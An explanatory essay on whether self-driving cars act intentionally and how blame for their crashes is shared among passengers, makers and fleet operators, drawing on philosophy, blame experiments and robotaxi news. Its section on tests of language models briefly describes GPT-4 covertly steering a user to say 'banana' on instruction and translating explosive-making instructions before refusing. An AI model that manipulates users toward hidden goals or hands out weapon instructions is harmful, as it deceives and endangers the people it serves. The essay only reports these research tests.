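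Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim to find only incomplete evidence of intention, partly because they don't know what the car believes. They also need an accurate model of the surroundings and a policy they can analyse, which a neural network doesn't readily provide. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) keeps the intention quotient and again takes agency into account.

### Tests on trained agents and language models

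Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural test that works without knowing the agent's utilities. An experimenter guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, the outcome was at least part of its reason for the original policy, provided that the experimenter guaranteed no more than necessary. They prove that this test agrees with their main definition if the agent always chooses the best policy, whatever the experimenter changes, and switches policy only when it gains from switching.

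Like List and Pettit's conditions, this test is easy to satisfy. Even a thermostat passes, because it turns off the heating if a wood fire warms the room. Ward and colleagues admit that their test covers a very broad range of systems, and think it suits a system better the more that system resembles a rational agent.

They first applied it to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent must collect a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still headed for the end of the level, so getting the coin hadn't been a sufficient reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its behaviour, and Ward and colleagues conclude that it intended to get the coin. Similarly, a car that has only ever driven to one office might be following the address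 or just repeating the route, and nobody could tell which until the address changed.

The researchers then tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get help. In another conversation, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It dropped hints about a yellow fruit, and stopped when the user mentioned a banana but not an apple.

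In a third, more awkward case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user claimed to know already how to make it. Taken at face value, this means GPT-4 intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, the name may have made it put more weight on avoiding harm. The test can't distinguish these explanations, because the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. An engineer who edits a car's map to guarantee an outcome could run into the same problem if the edit also changes a speed limit.

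More recent experiments examine a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B find its way through grids to a goal square. It fetched a key in every trial where a locked door blocked the way, but in only 17 percent of trials where there was no door and the key was useless.

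Arghal and colleagues don't use Ward's definition, but removing the door is much like guaranteeing that the model can get through without the key. The drop suggests that the model had mostly gone for the key as a means of getting through. But useless keys still had some effect on it. Without the door, 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards the key, and when two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67 percent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

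They also reconstructed the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the reconstructed map. So an agent that keeps going the wrong way may still be pursuing its goal, like a car with an outdated map.

But an agent may fail to act on what it knows. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the same model's beliefs from its internal activity and its preferences from its choices, then calculated how much value the model lost by not taking the action that these beliefs and preferences favoured. Over 3,194 decisions, the average loss was 0.467 when the model had to act immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned, where 0 means perfect consistency. In three cases described in the paper, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and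 then walked into it.

This is a problem for definitions that explain an action by what the agent expected to gain from it. But some of the loss may only reflect poor estimates. Even after the model had reasoned, its estimated preferences predicted just 45 percent of its moves in new situations, with four moves to choose from. Okcu and colleagues don't claim to have identified the cause of each failure.

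Some trained agents learn by trial and error how to react to each situation, without predicting the results of their actions. Ashton and Franklin (2025) argue in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that such agents can still have intentions, just as people can act intentionally out of habit. They cite Antony Duff's legal definition of intention, which, much like Davidson's account, requires a desire and a belief but no plan. This strengthens the case that a driving network that turns images directly into a path can have intentions, though a belief about what the action might achieve may be hard to find in an agent that only reacts.

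### Preferences, purposes and blame

To apply Ward's main definition or Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, we need to know the agent's options and preferences. In the two-route example, any positive value for arriving would have given the same verdict, but in other cases the verdict depends on the agent's exact preferences. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. If Louis gains only from Rufus's death, he intends only that. If he gains equally from both deaths, he intends both, although the same bomb kills the same people. Engineers can read the penalties that a conventional route planner assigns to different roads, but a neural network that does most of the driving has no such list. Working out its preferences from its behaviour requires assumptions about how well it acts on them.

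None of the calculations shows whose goal arriving was. The result is the same whether the passenger typed in the address, a fleet operator assigned it, or a thief changed it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward's definition to a system's design, so that an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the system's architecture. That may show what the designers wanted, but they didn't choose this passenger's address.

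Intending a harm is also different from being responsible for it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define a separate degree of blameworthiness, which depends on how much more likely the action made the harm than an alternative would have. They reduce it if the alternative was burdensome. Suppose the car drives past the school when another street is open, which raises the chance of hitting a child from one in ten million to one in a million. That choice is slightly blameworthy even though the car doesn't intend to hit anyone.

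The formula doesn't always use what the agent actually believed. If a doctor prescribes a dangerous drug without reading the warnings, it uses the probabilities he would have known if he had read them. The same reasoning could apply to a company that ignored its own crash data. But the formula doesn't depend on whether the agent is a moral agent, so a car and a human driver who made the same choice with the same information could get the same score.

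## Do people see the car as acting on purpose?

In some experiments, ordinary people judge a self-driving car and a human driver alike. Petrovych, Thellman and Ziemke (2018), in *Human Interpretation of Goal-Directed Autonomous Car Behavior*, showed 49 people in Sweden pictures of a car doing eight ordinary things, each with a short description. Four scenes involved giving way at a crossing, two took place in a parking lot, and two were about charging the battery. Twenty-six participants saw a driver at the wheel, and the other 23 saw nearly identical scenes without one.

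The participants used a seven-point scale to rate how intentional the car's behaviour was. The average was 4.32 with a driver and 4.42 without, a difference that could easily be chance. They also explained the behaviour in similar ways in both cases, for example by a conscious goal or by something in the surroundings. But undesirable behaviour seemed more intentional without a driver (3.71 against 2.97). Perhaps people assume that a human drives badly by mistake, whereas software does what somebody programmed it to do.

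People agreed less about the driverless car. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, ratings of intention scored 0.96 with a driver and 0.80 without. Agreement on whether something in the surroundings had caused the behaviour fell from 0.64 to about zero. So although the average ratings were similar, people may be split over whether a driverless car acts intentionally.

The study was small, and only 17 of the 23 people in the driverless group said they noticed the car was driverless. Both groups also answered questions about "the car's behavior", so someone who rated it as intentional might have been thinking of the driver or the engineers.

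### Explanations by purpose and by cause

In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2025), Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues let people answer in their own words. They made 14 animated videos, each 5 to 15 seconds long, that show traffic from above. In one, a blue car turns a corner where a building blocks its view, then stops for pedestrians. In another, it brakes sharply when a ball rolls into the road, and a child comes out from behind a truck.

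Each of 54 Americans watched seven videos and learned where the blue car was going. Half read that it was a "self-driving car" and half simply that it was a "car". After each video they answered four prompts:

- Purpose: why did the car take these actions over different ones "to reach its goal"?
- Cause: how did the scenario influence the car to take these actions?
- Counterfactual: what changes to the scenario would make the car act differently?
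- Description: what did the car do?

Another 382 people rated the 986 answers to the first three prompts. They judged how much each answer was about the car's goals, desires or intentions, about other road users, and about the road layout or traffic laws. They also rated how satisfying, complete and detailed each answer was, and the researchers averaged these three ratings into a quality score.

Answers to the purpose prompt scored no better than answers to the cause prompt. Both scored slightly higher than the counterfactual answers, by an estimated 0.09 for purpose and 0.10 for cause. For the video with the pedestrians, one of the best purpose answers said that the car wanted to obey the law and keep the pedestrians safe. It scored 4.8 out of 5, while a cause answer that mentioned the waiting pedestrians and the sharp turn scored 4.78. The counterfactual prompt didn't ask for an explanation,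 so its answers were unsurprisingly less satisfying as explanations.

Whatever the prompt, people gave higher ratings to answers they thought covered the car's goals in more detail. That detail predicted the ratings better than detail about other road users or the road. But 73 percent of the answers mixed at least two kinds of explanation, so most people weren't choosing between purpose and cause.

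Gyevnar and colleagues also found purposive words in 38 percent of the plain descriptions, and concluded that people naturally treat the car as an agent even when they only describe what it does. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the count included "need to" and "have to", and someone who writes that the car had to stop may not be thinking of its purposes.

Whether the writer had explained a "car" or a "self-driving car" made no difference to the ratings. This suggests that people write about the two in much the same way. But the writers who explained a "car" never read that a human was driving it, and the raters' questions called the car self-driving both times, so the result doesn't show that people think both have the same kind of mind.

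### Do people mean it literally?

People rate a self-driving car's capacity for planning fairly low when asked about it directly. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 975 Americans each rated 13 out of 26 things, including a rock, a chicken, an adult human and a Tesla with the company's Full Self-Driving software. One question was how far each could "make plans and work towards goals", and another was about self-control. On the two questions together, an adult human averaged 94 out of 100, the Tesla scored about the same as the chicken, and no AI system reached 40.

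These numbers are evidence against the idea that most people literally believe a car has purposes in the way its passenger does. They might believe it has purposes of a more limited kind, as many people believe chickens do. Or they may just find it convenient to talk about what the car is trying to do. Gyevnar and colleagues allow for this, and point out that people also say a laptop "won't talk to the printer". For Dennett, a convenient description that predicts well would be enough for the car to have an intention, but most people who talk this way about a printer don't hold his theory.

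The wording of the questions probably also explains part of the results. Petrovych and colleagues offered "a conscious goal" as a possible cause, and Gyevnar and colleagues told the writers the car's goal before they wrote. A better test would show people the car without mentioning goals, ask what happened, and then ask whether they meant their answer literally.

Even what people say about a machine when asked directly may not predict how they judge it. *Intelligence brings responsibility* describes an experiment with an AI driving assistant. When the car crashed, participants rated the human driver 28 points less responsible if the assistant was active than if it was inactive, and they rated the assistant 47 points more responsible. When there was no crash, the assistant's rating rose by 137 points, so it got much more credit than blame. Yet Longin, who discusses the study in PsyPost's *Held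 responsible yet mere tools*, says the participants insisted that such assistants were just tools.

### Blame when a human and a car share the driving

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked Americans about hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. In the first study, 786 people read about cars with two drivers, one to drive and one to monitor and step in. Either could be a human or a machine. In some crashes, the first driver was on a safe course and the second wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the first driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second failed to step in, so both made a mistake.

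Participants rated each driver from 0 to 100 for blame and for having caused the death. The two ratings followed the same pattern, so the researchers combined them:

| Who drives and who monitors | What goes wrong | Human's rating | Machine's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine drives, human monitors | Human wrongly swerves | 87 | 16 |
| Human drives, machine monitors | Machine wrongly swerves | 19 | 84 |
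| Machine drives, human monitors | Both fail to avoid the pedestrian | 73 | 57 |
| Human drives, machine monitors | Both fail to avoid the pedestrian | 78 | 53 |

When only one driver made a mistake, people put most of the blame on that driver, whether human or machine. When both did, people blamed the human more, in either role, so they weren't simply blaming whoever was supposed to catch the other's mistake. They also rated the human and the machine about equally competent. When two machines shared the driving and both failed, each got a blame score of about 68, so the machine paired with a human seems to have been blamed less because there was a human to blame.

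A second study, with 779 people, found the same pattern. In a third, which used dilemmas where the car had to hit either one person or five, the difference between human and machine disappeared. The main result may therefore hold only when both drivers have clearly made a mistake.

The fatal Tesla crash of 2016 was one such case, since neither the software nor the man in the car braked for the truck. Awad and colleagues recall a rumour, which later turned out to be unsupported, that he had been watching a Harry Potter film. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, warns in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that the public, and perhaps the courts, would tend to let carmakers off in such cases.

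*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two studies comparing automated cars with human drivers who made mistakes. People took into account how difficult the situation was, but still blamed the automated cars more. The results of Awad and colleagues concern shared driving, which explains some of the contrast with these findings, but not all of it, since in their second study a human and a machine that each drove alone and failed to swerve both scored 76.

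*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that people blamed whoever broke a norm, and blamed humans and machines equally for doing so. Its three studies, with 628 participants, covered driving, medical and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted independently. In the third study, the more people blamed one, the less they blamed the other. This suggests that the extra blame humans receive in shared driving has something to do with the sharing, rather than a general reluctance to blame machines.

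Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues found in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* that people blame a human more if the machine has a manual mode, even if the human could use it only in theory. A manual mode also reduces the blame on the manufacturer and the AI, according to ACSH's *The Illusion of Control*. This may be because a manual mode makes people more likely to think the human caused the accident.

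The option to take over may be of little use in practice. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, point out that drivers find it hard to take over immediately when the automation fails. They argue that it is unreasonable to expect drivers to stay vigilant enough to do so, though people still seem to hold them primarily responsible.

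### Blame for a passenger with no controls

A passenger in a driverless taxi has much less to do with the crash than a supervising driver, but people judge her somewhat differently from a passenger in an ordinary taxi. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) reports seven experiments with 2,668 participants. It compares the owner of a fully automated car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in a taxi with a human driver. None of the three controlled the vehicle, and the pedestrian's injury was the same each time. Participants still held the owner and the driverless taxi passenger more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger.

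The result was the same for participants from China and South Korea, whether they imagined themselves in the situation or judged somebody else, and whether or not the user was in the car. Participants expected users of driverless cars to foresee what might happen, but didn't think these users had more control. This seems odd at first, since people who take ordinary taxis also know that taxis sometimes crash. Perhaps participants saw a driverless ride as a gamble on new technology. If so, the difference may shrink as such rides become routine.

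Awad and colleagues had already recorded some blame for passengers. In their second study, the human in a fully automated car scored about 30 for blame when the car killed somebody. But even drivers who did nothing wrong scored between 19 and 24 in the shared cars, so people may just be reluctant to use the bottom of the scale. The comparison with the ordinary taxi in Zhai and colleagues' experiments is better evidence, because any such reluctance should affect the ratings of both passengers.

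Taking away control does seem to reduce blame a great deal. *In the loop, out of sync* reports two experiments with 780 people about a hospital AI that wrongly gave a patient low priority, after which the patient died. People held the nurse much less responsible if she had no part in the decision than if she had to approve it or could step in, and the latter two cases differed little. They held the AI equally responsible in all three cases, even when they blamed the nurse less. These experiments compared having control with having none, whereas Zhai and colleagues compared people who all had none. So the driverless-taxi passenger may well get much less blame than a supervising driver and still get more than she would in an ordinary taxi.

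People may hold themselves to a stricter standard at work. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, surveyed 34 staff at a Japanese fire station about a future ambulance that would drive itself without the crew having to touch the wheel or pedals. When asked who would be most responsible for a crash on a non-emergency trip, 21 chose the crew, 8 the driving system or its manufacturer, and 5 the fire department. For emergency trips, the numbers were 19, 9 and 6. The 18 who chose the crew both times assigned them about 85 percent of the responsibility.

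One survey respondent said they wouldn't use automated driving at all if the driver could be held responsible for a crash. The survey was small, and an ambulance crew has professional duties that a taxi passenger doesn't, but taxi users have a similar worry. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) lists accountability after an accident among their concerns, along with discomfort about handing over life-and-death control.

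### Does talk of purpose mislead people?

Critics worry that a company could hide its own part in a crash by talking about what the car wanted. Gyevnar and colleagues see advantages in explaining a car's behavior by its goals, but they warn that such explanations could draw attention away from its designers. This could also happen by accident, if an engineer adds a sentence such as "The car wanted to avoid the pedestrian" only to make a report easier to read.

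There is some evidence for this worry. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) reports three studies of AI wrongdoing in which people who saw more of a mind in an AI were more likely to blame it, and cautions against using AI as a scapegoat. Ladak and colleagues found that people gave the Tesla 55 out of 100 for moral agency, about the same as a chimpanzee, and warn that this could deflect blame from the car's makers. However, half of that score came from a question about how wrong it would be for the car to harm a person. Someone could answer "very wrong" out of concern for the victim without thinking the car deserves any blame.

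Defenders of talking about the car as if it acts on purpose reply that most people have no better way to deal with it. A cyclist at a junction can't read the car's code, so she has to predict its next turn from where it seems to be going. On this view, nobody is deceived as long as everyone knows the car is a machine.

Treating the car as acting on purpose seems to work for predicting its destination and next turn, but it may also lead people to assume that the car understands what a human driver would. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Its software made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians. Someone who expected the car to try not to hit them would have understood what the engineers wanted but mispredicted what the car would do. We also don't know how much explanations by purpose help people predict a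 car's behavior. Gyevnar and colleagues measured whether people liked such explanations and left that question open.

People can talk about a car's purposes and still hold the company responsible, just as they can talk about a dog's purposes and still hold its owner responsible. Awad and colleagues got similar ratings whether they asked about the car or the company, and suggest that some people who blame the car may want to punish the company. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* summarises an earlier survey, which found that people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, and expected developers to pay more. When a human shares the driving, the human is more likely to be made the scapegoat.

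To test directly whether wording affects blame, researchers could give two groups crash reports that differ only in how they describe the car's action. One group would read that the car "was trying to get into the turning lane" and the other that the software "selected a lane change", and both would rate how much they blame the company. None of the driving experiments described here did this. Until one does, it would be a sensible precaution for people writing crash reports to state who decided how the car should behave as well as what it was trying to do.

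## How is responsibility divided between the passenger and the companies?

On February 14, 2016, one of Google's self-driving test cars hit a bus in Mountain View, California. Nobody was injured. Human drivers had always gotten the blame for earlier collisions with Google's cars. This time Google admitted it bore "some responsibility" and promised to make its software better at predicting what buses and other large vehicles do.

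Nyholm models a case on this crash, and Köhler calls the case "Company". A human travels in a self-driving car whose makers monitor its performance and regularly update it so that it drives the way they think it should. Nyholm thinks the makers are then mainly responsible for how it drives. In "Driver", by contrast, he holds the supervising human responsible.

The person in Google's car belonged to Google's organisation, but Nyholm then considers an ordinary customer who has bought the car. She sets the end, such as going to the grocery store, and the company determines the means. He describes the car as collaborating with both, since it carries out her travel plans and helps the company serve her. But she and the company may not be collaborating with each other in any obvious way. He admits that this makes it hard to tell who is responsible for which part of what the car does, and he doesn't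 try to settle the question.

Distinguishing the end from the means helps to assign responsibility for many crashes. If the car brakes too late for a cyclist, the means have failed, and the passenger's wish to be at home has little to do with it. Her choice of destination would matter more if the destination was itself dangerous, for example if she sent the car to a street she knew was flooded. The distinction helps less with a private car that she has to supervise, because she then has a part in the means too.

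### Five questions about control

To find out which humans are responsible, Nyholm suggests five questions about who supervises the car, who can stop it, and so on. The answers for a private car that its owner has to supervise are very different from those for a driverless taxi whose passenger has fallen asleep:

| Question | Supervised private car | Driverless taxi, passenger asleep |
|---|---|---|
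| Who supervises and controls the car? | The driver during the trip, the maker through updates | The company, through its software and remote staff |
| Who can start it, take over or stop it? | The driver | The passenger started the trip, but while she sleeps it is up to the company to stop it |
| Whose preferences about driving style does it follow? | Mostly the maker's, within any settings the driver can change | The company's |
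| Who is better placed to observe how it behaves on the road? | The driver on this street, the maker across thousands of trips | The company |
| Who understands, at least roughly, how it works? | The maker, and the driver as far as supervising requires | The company |

Nyholm adds that people can be responsible because of what they own or the role they have, even without direct control. For instance, the owner of a private car has to keep it in good repair. A taxi passenger doesn't own the car but still has to behave decently in it.

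Some passengers fall asleep in driverless taxis. The Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026) describes how Ditto Kasendar dozed off in a Waymo during a six-minute trip home from a birthday party. A remote assistant tried repeatedly to wake him through the car's speakers, then called 911. Nearly an hour after the trip ended, firefighters opened the door and asked whether he was OK.

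Police and firefighters in Austin call such riders "sleepers". The city recorded 99 calls about them in Waymo's first nine months there, and Austin officials put the number in San Francisco at 250 for 2025. If the remote assistant can't tell whether the rider is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack, although only about 3 percent of the calls end with a trip to the hospital. The companies don't publish figures. The calls don't include riders who woke up in time, so the number who sleep on the way home is probably much higher.

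A car that needed its passenger to watch the road could not have taken Kasendar home. In a driverless taxi, remote staff can instead watch the passenger through cameras inside the car. The company can also end the ride against the passenger's wishes. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) reports that Waymo disabled a taxi and alerted the police when two 15-year-olds were allegedly drinking alcohol and shooting toy guns from it.

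So if a taxi hits a cyclist while its passenger is asleep, all five answers point to the company, or to the several companies that share its work. It would make little difference if the passenger were awake, because nobody expects her to look up, though she might press the stop button if she did.

She can still be responsible for other things, such as the mess she leaves. Waymo charges riders $50 for cleaning if they report a spill themselves and $100 if the next passenger finds it. Responsibility is less clear when a sleeping rider ties up an ambulance. The rider may have got into the car drunk, but the company chose to run cars with nobody on board who could wake him. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told the Los Angeles Times that a company loses much of its incentive to act when someone else takes on the responsibility. He thinks local governments are "massively subsidizing" automated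 driving in this way. That seems a good reason to put most of this responsibility on the company too, though a rider who passes out every weekend can foresee the problem.

### Could a crash leave nobody responsible?

Mark Coeckelbergh applies the usual argument for a responsibility gap, which appeals to a lack of control and foresight, to the person in the car. To be responsible, she must control what she is doing and know what she is doing, two conditions that go back to Aristotle. Coeckelbergh adds that responsibility is always *to* somebody, so she must also perceive the others on the road as people to whom she owes something. If the machine does all the driving, she meets none of these conditions. He assumes here that all agency passes to the machine. He allows that people may keep some of it in a partly automated car, although he worries that they will lose their skills and pay less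 attention.

The argument fits the sleeping passenger very well, but it would take a separate argument to excuse the companies. Their engineers consciously decided how much room the cars should leave for cyclists. They can also know a good deal about how their cars behave around cyclists in general, even if they never see this particular cyclist.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that if makers had to bear the main responsibility for crashes, they might stop developing cars that would save lives. Even a 5 percent reduction in accidents would save hundreds of lives a year in a country like the United States. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would still hold makers liable in cases like the Ford Pinto, where the company knew about major safety defects and thought it too expensive to fix them. Their argument is a practical one about how large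 a burden makers should carry, and it doesn't show that makers are never to blame.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also consider a duty on users to watch the road and intervene. Such a duty is fair as long as people can prevent accidents that way. But according to German statistics for 2005 to 2009, cars had only about one accident with injuries every 1.46 million kilometres, and a self-driving car that is fit for sale should have fewer. Hardly anyone can sit idle and stay alert for something that happens so rarely. Once people typically can't intervene in time, they argue, a state that blamed them for failing to do so would defame them by telling the public something false about them. They also note that a duty to intervene would rule out napping on the way and riding home drunk, which some passengers now do.

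Everyone who uses a self-driving car still knowingly exposes others to a small risk. If one user's car hits a child and another's doesn't, both users have done the same thing, so Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reject blaming the unlucky one for the accident. They suggest that all users share the costs through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps partly according to how far they travel. Suppose that self-driving cars cover 500 million miles a year and cause $50 million in harm. A charge based only on distance would be ten cents a mile, so a passenger would pay 30 cents for a three-mile ride home, whether or not it ended in a crash.

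A taxi company could pay this and add it to the fare. But the scheme is fair only if the users impose similar risks, and Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin limit it to cars that are well maintained and up to date. A company that skips repairs should pay a higher premium than one that doesn't, and it would also deserve blame.

An insurance payment may not satisfy the cyclist's family. John Danaher says that people who suffer harm usually want to punish somebody for it. But a robot isn't a fit target for punishment, and if no human is fully responsible for what it did, there is no fit target. Danaher calls this a retribution gap, and Nyholm thinks many people would feel that a general tax or insurance scheme isn't enough to fill it.

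Danaher is probably right that people would want to punish someone, but this is weak evidence that anyone deserves punishment, because people can feel the same way after a pure accident. The greater danger may be that they punish the wrong person, such as the passenger in a driverless taxi. Participants in the blame experiments judged that passenger more harshly than a passenger in an ordinary taxi.

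### Sharing out the blame

Nyholm sees little room for gaps in responsibility as long as people can control and update the cars, because some human is then always in charge. Replying to him, Roos de Jong agrees that the car doesn't act independently of humans, but objects that naming the humans involved doesn't show how to divide responsibility among them. One person may be able to stop the car, another to update it and another to observe it, while the car drives the way a fourth person prefers. Nyholm's questions would then have four different answers, and he gives no rule for combining them.

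In de Jong's example, a car crashes halfway to the grocery store because it was in the wrong place at the wrong time. The passenger who wanted groceries and the people behind the navigation software aren't working together, and their interests may differ, but deciding whom to blame doesn't seem hard here. Nobody would blame a passenger for asking an ordinary taxi driver to take her to the store, and if the car was merely unlucky, the programmers may have done nothing wrong either.

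The objection is stronger when several companies are involved. Suppose a taxi kills a cyclist because one of its sensors was dirty. The maker of the driving system had advised daily cleaning but hadn't explained why. The fleet operator had the sensors cleaned every other day to save money, and its contractor missed a spot. If we blame each company only for its own small mistake, the total blame may be much less than a death seems to warrant.

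One remedy for the retribution gap would be to decide in advance that the senior managers of one company answer for every crash, as a commander answers for his troops. De Jong follows Danaher in doubting that this would work. People may find it unfair to punish managers for a crash they could hardly have anticipated, and if a court punishes them lightly for that reason, the gap returns.

De Jong concludes that worries about responsibility gaps are still justified. That goes too far if the only problem is that we can't work out each party's share. In the example of the dirty sensor, all three companies did something wrong, so responsibility isn't missing. The cyclist's family may not notice much difference if each company blames the other two. But better maintenance records and clearer contracts would help settle the shares, which they couldn't do if nobody was responsible.

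In 2025, Gong proposed dividing responsibility according to how much control each party has and how much it expects to benefit. The passenger in a driverless taxi gets a ride home, which cost Kasendar $8, and has no control over the driving. The company has nearly all the control and collects the whole fleet's fares. Benefit seems to be the better guide to who should pay, but blame seems to depend more on control. A passenger who urgently needs to get home benefits more from the ride than one who is just bored, but she isn't more to blame if the car hits someone.

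### Too little control, or too many people?

In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) deny that there are any responsibility gaps. They argue that when an autonomous machine causes harm, either nobody deserves blame or somebody deserves it indirectly, such as an engineer, a manufacturer or a regulator. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we can still blame him for getting into the car. Similarly, engineers who were careless last year can be to blame for a crash today.

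In a later article, *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. Such a gap is supposed to exist when blame is fitting for what a machine did, but no human can be to blame for it. But if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can't be a reason to do something impossible. So blame can't be both fitting and impossible.

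Whether this gets rid of the problem depends on how we define a gap. On Johannes Himmelreich's definition, there is a gap if nobody is responsible for what a minimal agent did, although a human who had done the same thing would have been. That definition is coherent, but Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that a human adult is the wrong comparison. Young children aren't moral agents either, and it doesn't trouble us that they don't deserve blame. This is a fair reply about the child's own blame, but if a child runs into the road, we do want to know who was supposed to be looking after it.

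They think the real problem is what they call a control gap. An agent has one if its actual control over its actions is worse than the moral control it ought to have, or at least imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A car presumably lacks this ability, but engineers can build it to behave as if it had it, for instance by keeping out of an ambulance's way. The Los Angeles Times reports that in July 2026 the US road safety agency wrote to the companies, saying that some self-driving cars were driving through emergency scenes, ignoring flares and traffic cones and obstructing ambulances. If the resulting risk is higher than we should accept from such machines, those cars have a control gap. The people who design, make and regulate them then have a duty to close it, even if no patient has died yet.

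A passenger who only orders a taxi has no such duty, since she neither builds nor regulates it. But humans can have control gaps too. A woman who has been drinking and has to supervise her private car would have one, and she would be responsible for avoiding it.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the trouble with AI is that too many people are responsible, in a sense he calls strict moral answerability. People who caused or contributed to a harm are answerable for it if they had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. His model is a lorry driver, imagined by the philosopher Bernard Williams, who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous of him to walk away. He owes the parents an answer, even if he can only tell them that he did his best and it wasn't enough.

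When a self-driving car causes harm, many people may be in the lorry driver's position. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer named Carol designed software that speeds up the car when the road is clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well on wet roads. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, so Carol and Dan both have to answer for it. The people who tested the car, approved it or designed its warnings may have to answer for it too, and none of them can avoid this by blaming the others.

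According to Kiener, it isn't practical to demand answers from everyone, but it would be arbitrary and unjust to pick out only a few. One solution is for somebody to take responsibility voluntarily, so that others can hold them answerable without injustice. Google's admission after the bus crash looks like an example.

It is less clear whether a sleeping passenger has to answer for the crash too. Kiener assumes that everyone involved in developing or using AI has a general obligation to guard against the usual risks, and the passenger contributed to the crash by ordering the ride. Taken literally, this makes her answerable. But she could only reply that she wanted to go home and was asleep, and we wouldn't demand such a reply from someone who had dozed off in an ordinary taxi. It seems more sensible to say that a passenger with no part in the driving has no obligation to guard against the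 car's mistakes, in which case she doesn't meet Kiener's condition.

Someone worried about blame may object that Kiener hasn't addressed it, since being answerable doesn't imply being at fault. He replies that blame is still appropriate if the answers reveal a fault. If they don't, he thinks critics must explain why we need more than a fair practice of answering. Danaher's point about punishment suggests that many people would want more, but it doesn't show that they would be right to want it.

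Llorca Albareda (2024), in *Uncovering the Gap*, argues that the responsibility gap reduces to one of two older problems, depending on what kind of agent the AI is. If the AI is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, we should understand it as a responsible collective agent. If it can't bear responsibility, whether or not it is a moral agent in some weaker sense, we are left with the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to say who is responsible. Nyholm and Köhler both deny that the car can be responsible, so on their views a crash should raise the problem of many hands.

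For a large company, we could answer that problem by blaming the company itself. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks point out that philosophers often regard companies as moral agents, partly because a company's procedures can produce decisions that none of its members directly supports. A taxi company could then be to blame for a death even if each engineer's mistake was too small to deserve blame. This would deal with the problem of many hands inside one company, but we would still have to divide the blame among the three companies that share responsibility for the dirty sensor.

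Llorca Albareda does think AI adds something new. People now have to answer for huge databases and for the criteria they use in training, and there are far more of these systems than of most earlier technologies. Both points apply to self-driving taxis. If a company's training data contain too few cyclists at night, every car in its fleet may have the same weakness.

### Whose reasons should the car respond to?

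One of the ways to close a control gap, according to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, is meaningful human control. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out a theory of it in 2018. They don't require anyone to have a hand on the wheel, since a person can hold a wheel without being able to prevent anything. Their theory has two conditions:

- The system must respond to the reasons of the right people and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
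- We must be able to trace what it does to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold her responsible for it.

Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later applied the theory to self-driving cars and ordered the reasons by how close they are to the car's movements. An immediate reason explains a single movement, as when the car brakes because a cyclist is in the way. A plan such as getting home is more distant, because it explains the whole trip but doesn't determine each movement. Aims that a whole society shares, such as safe streets, are even more distant.

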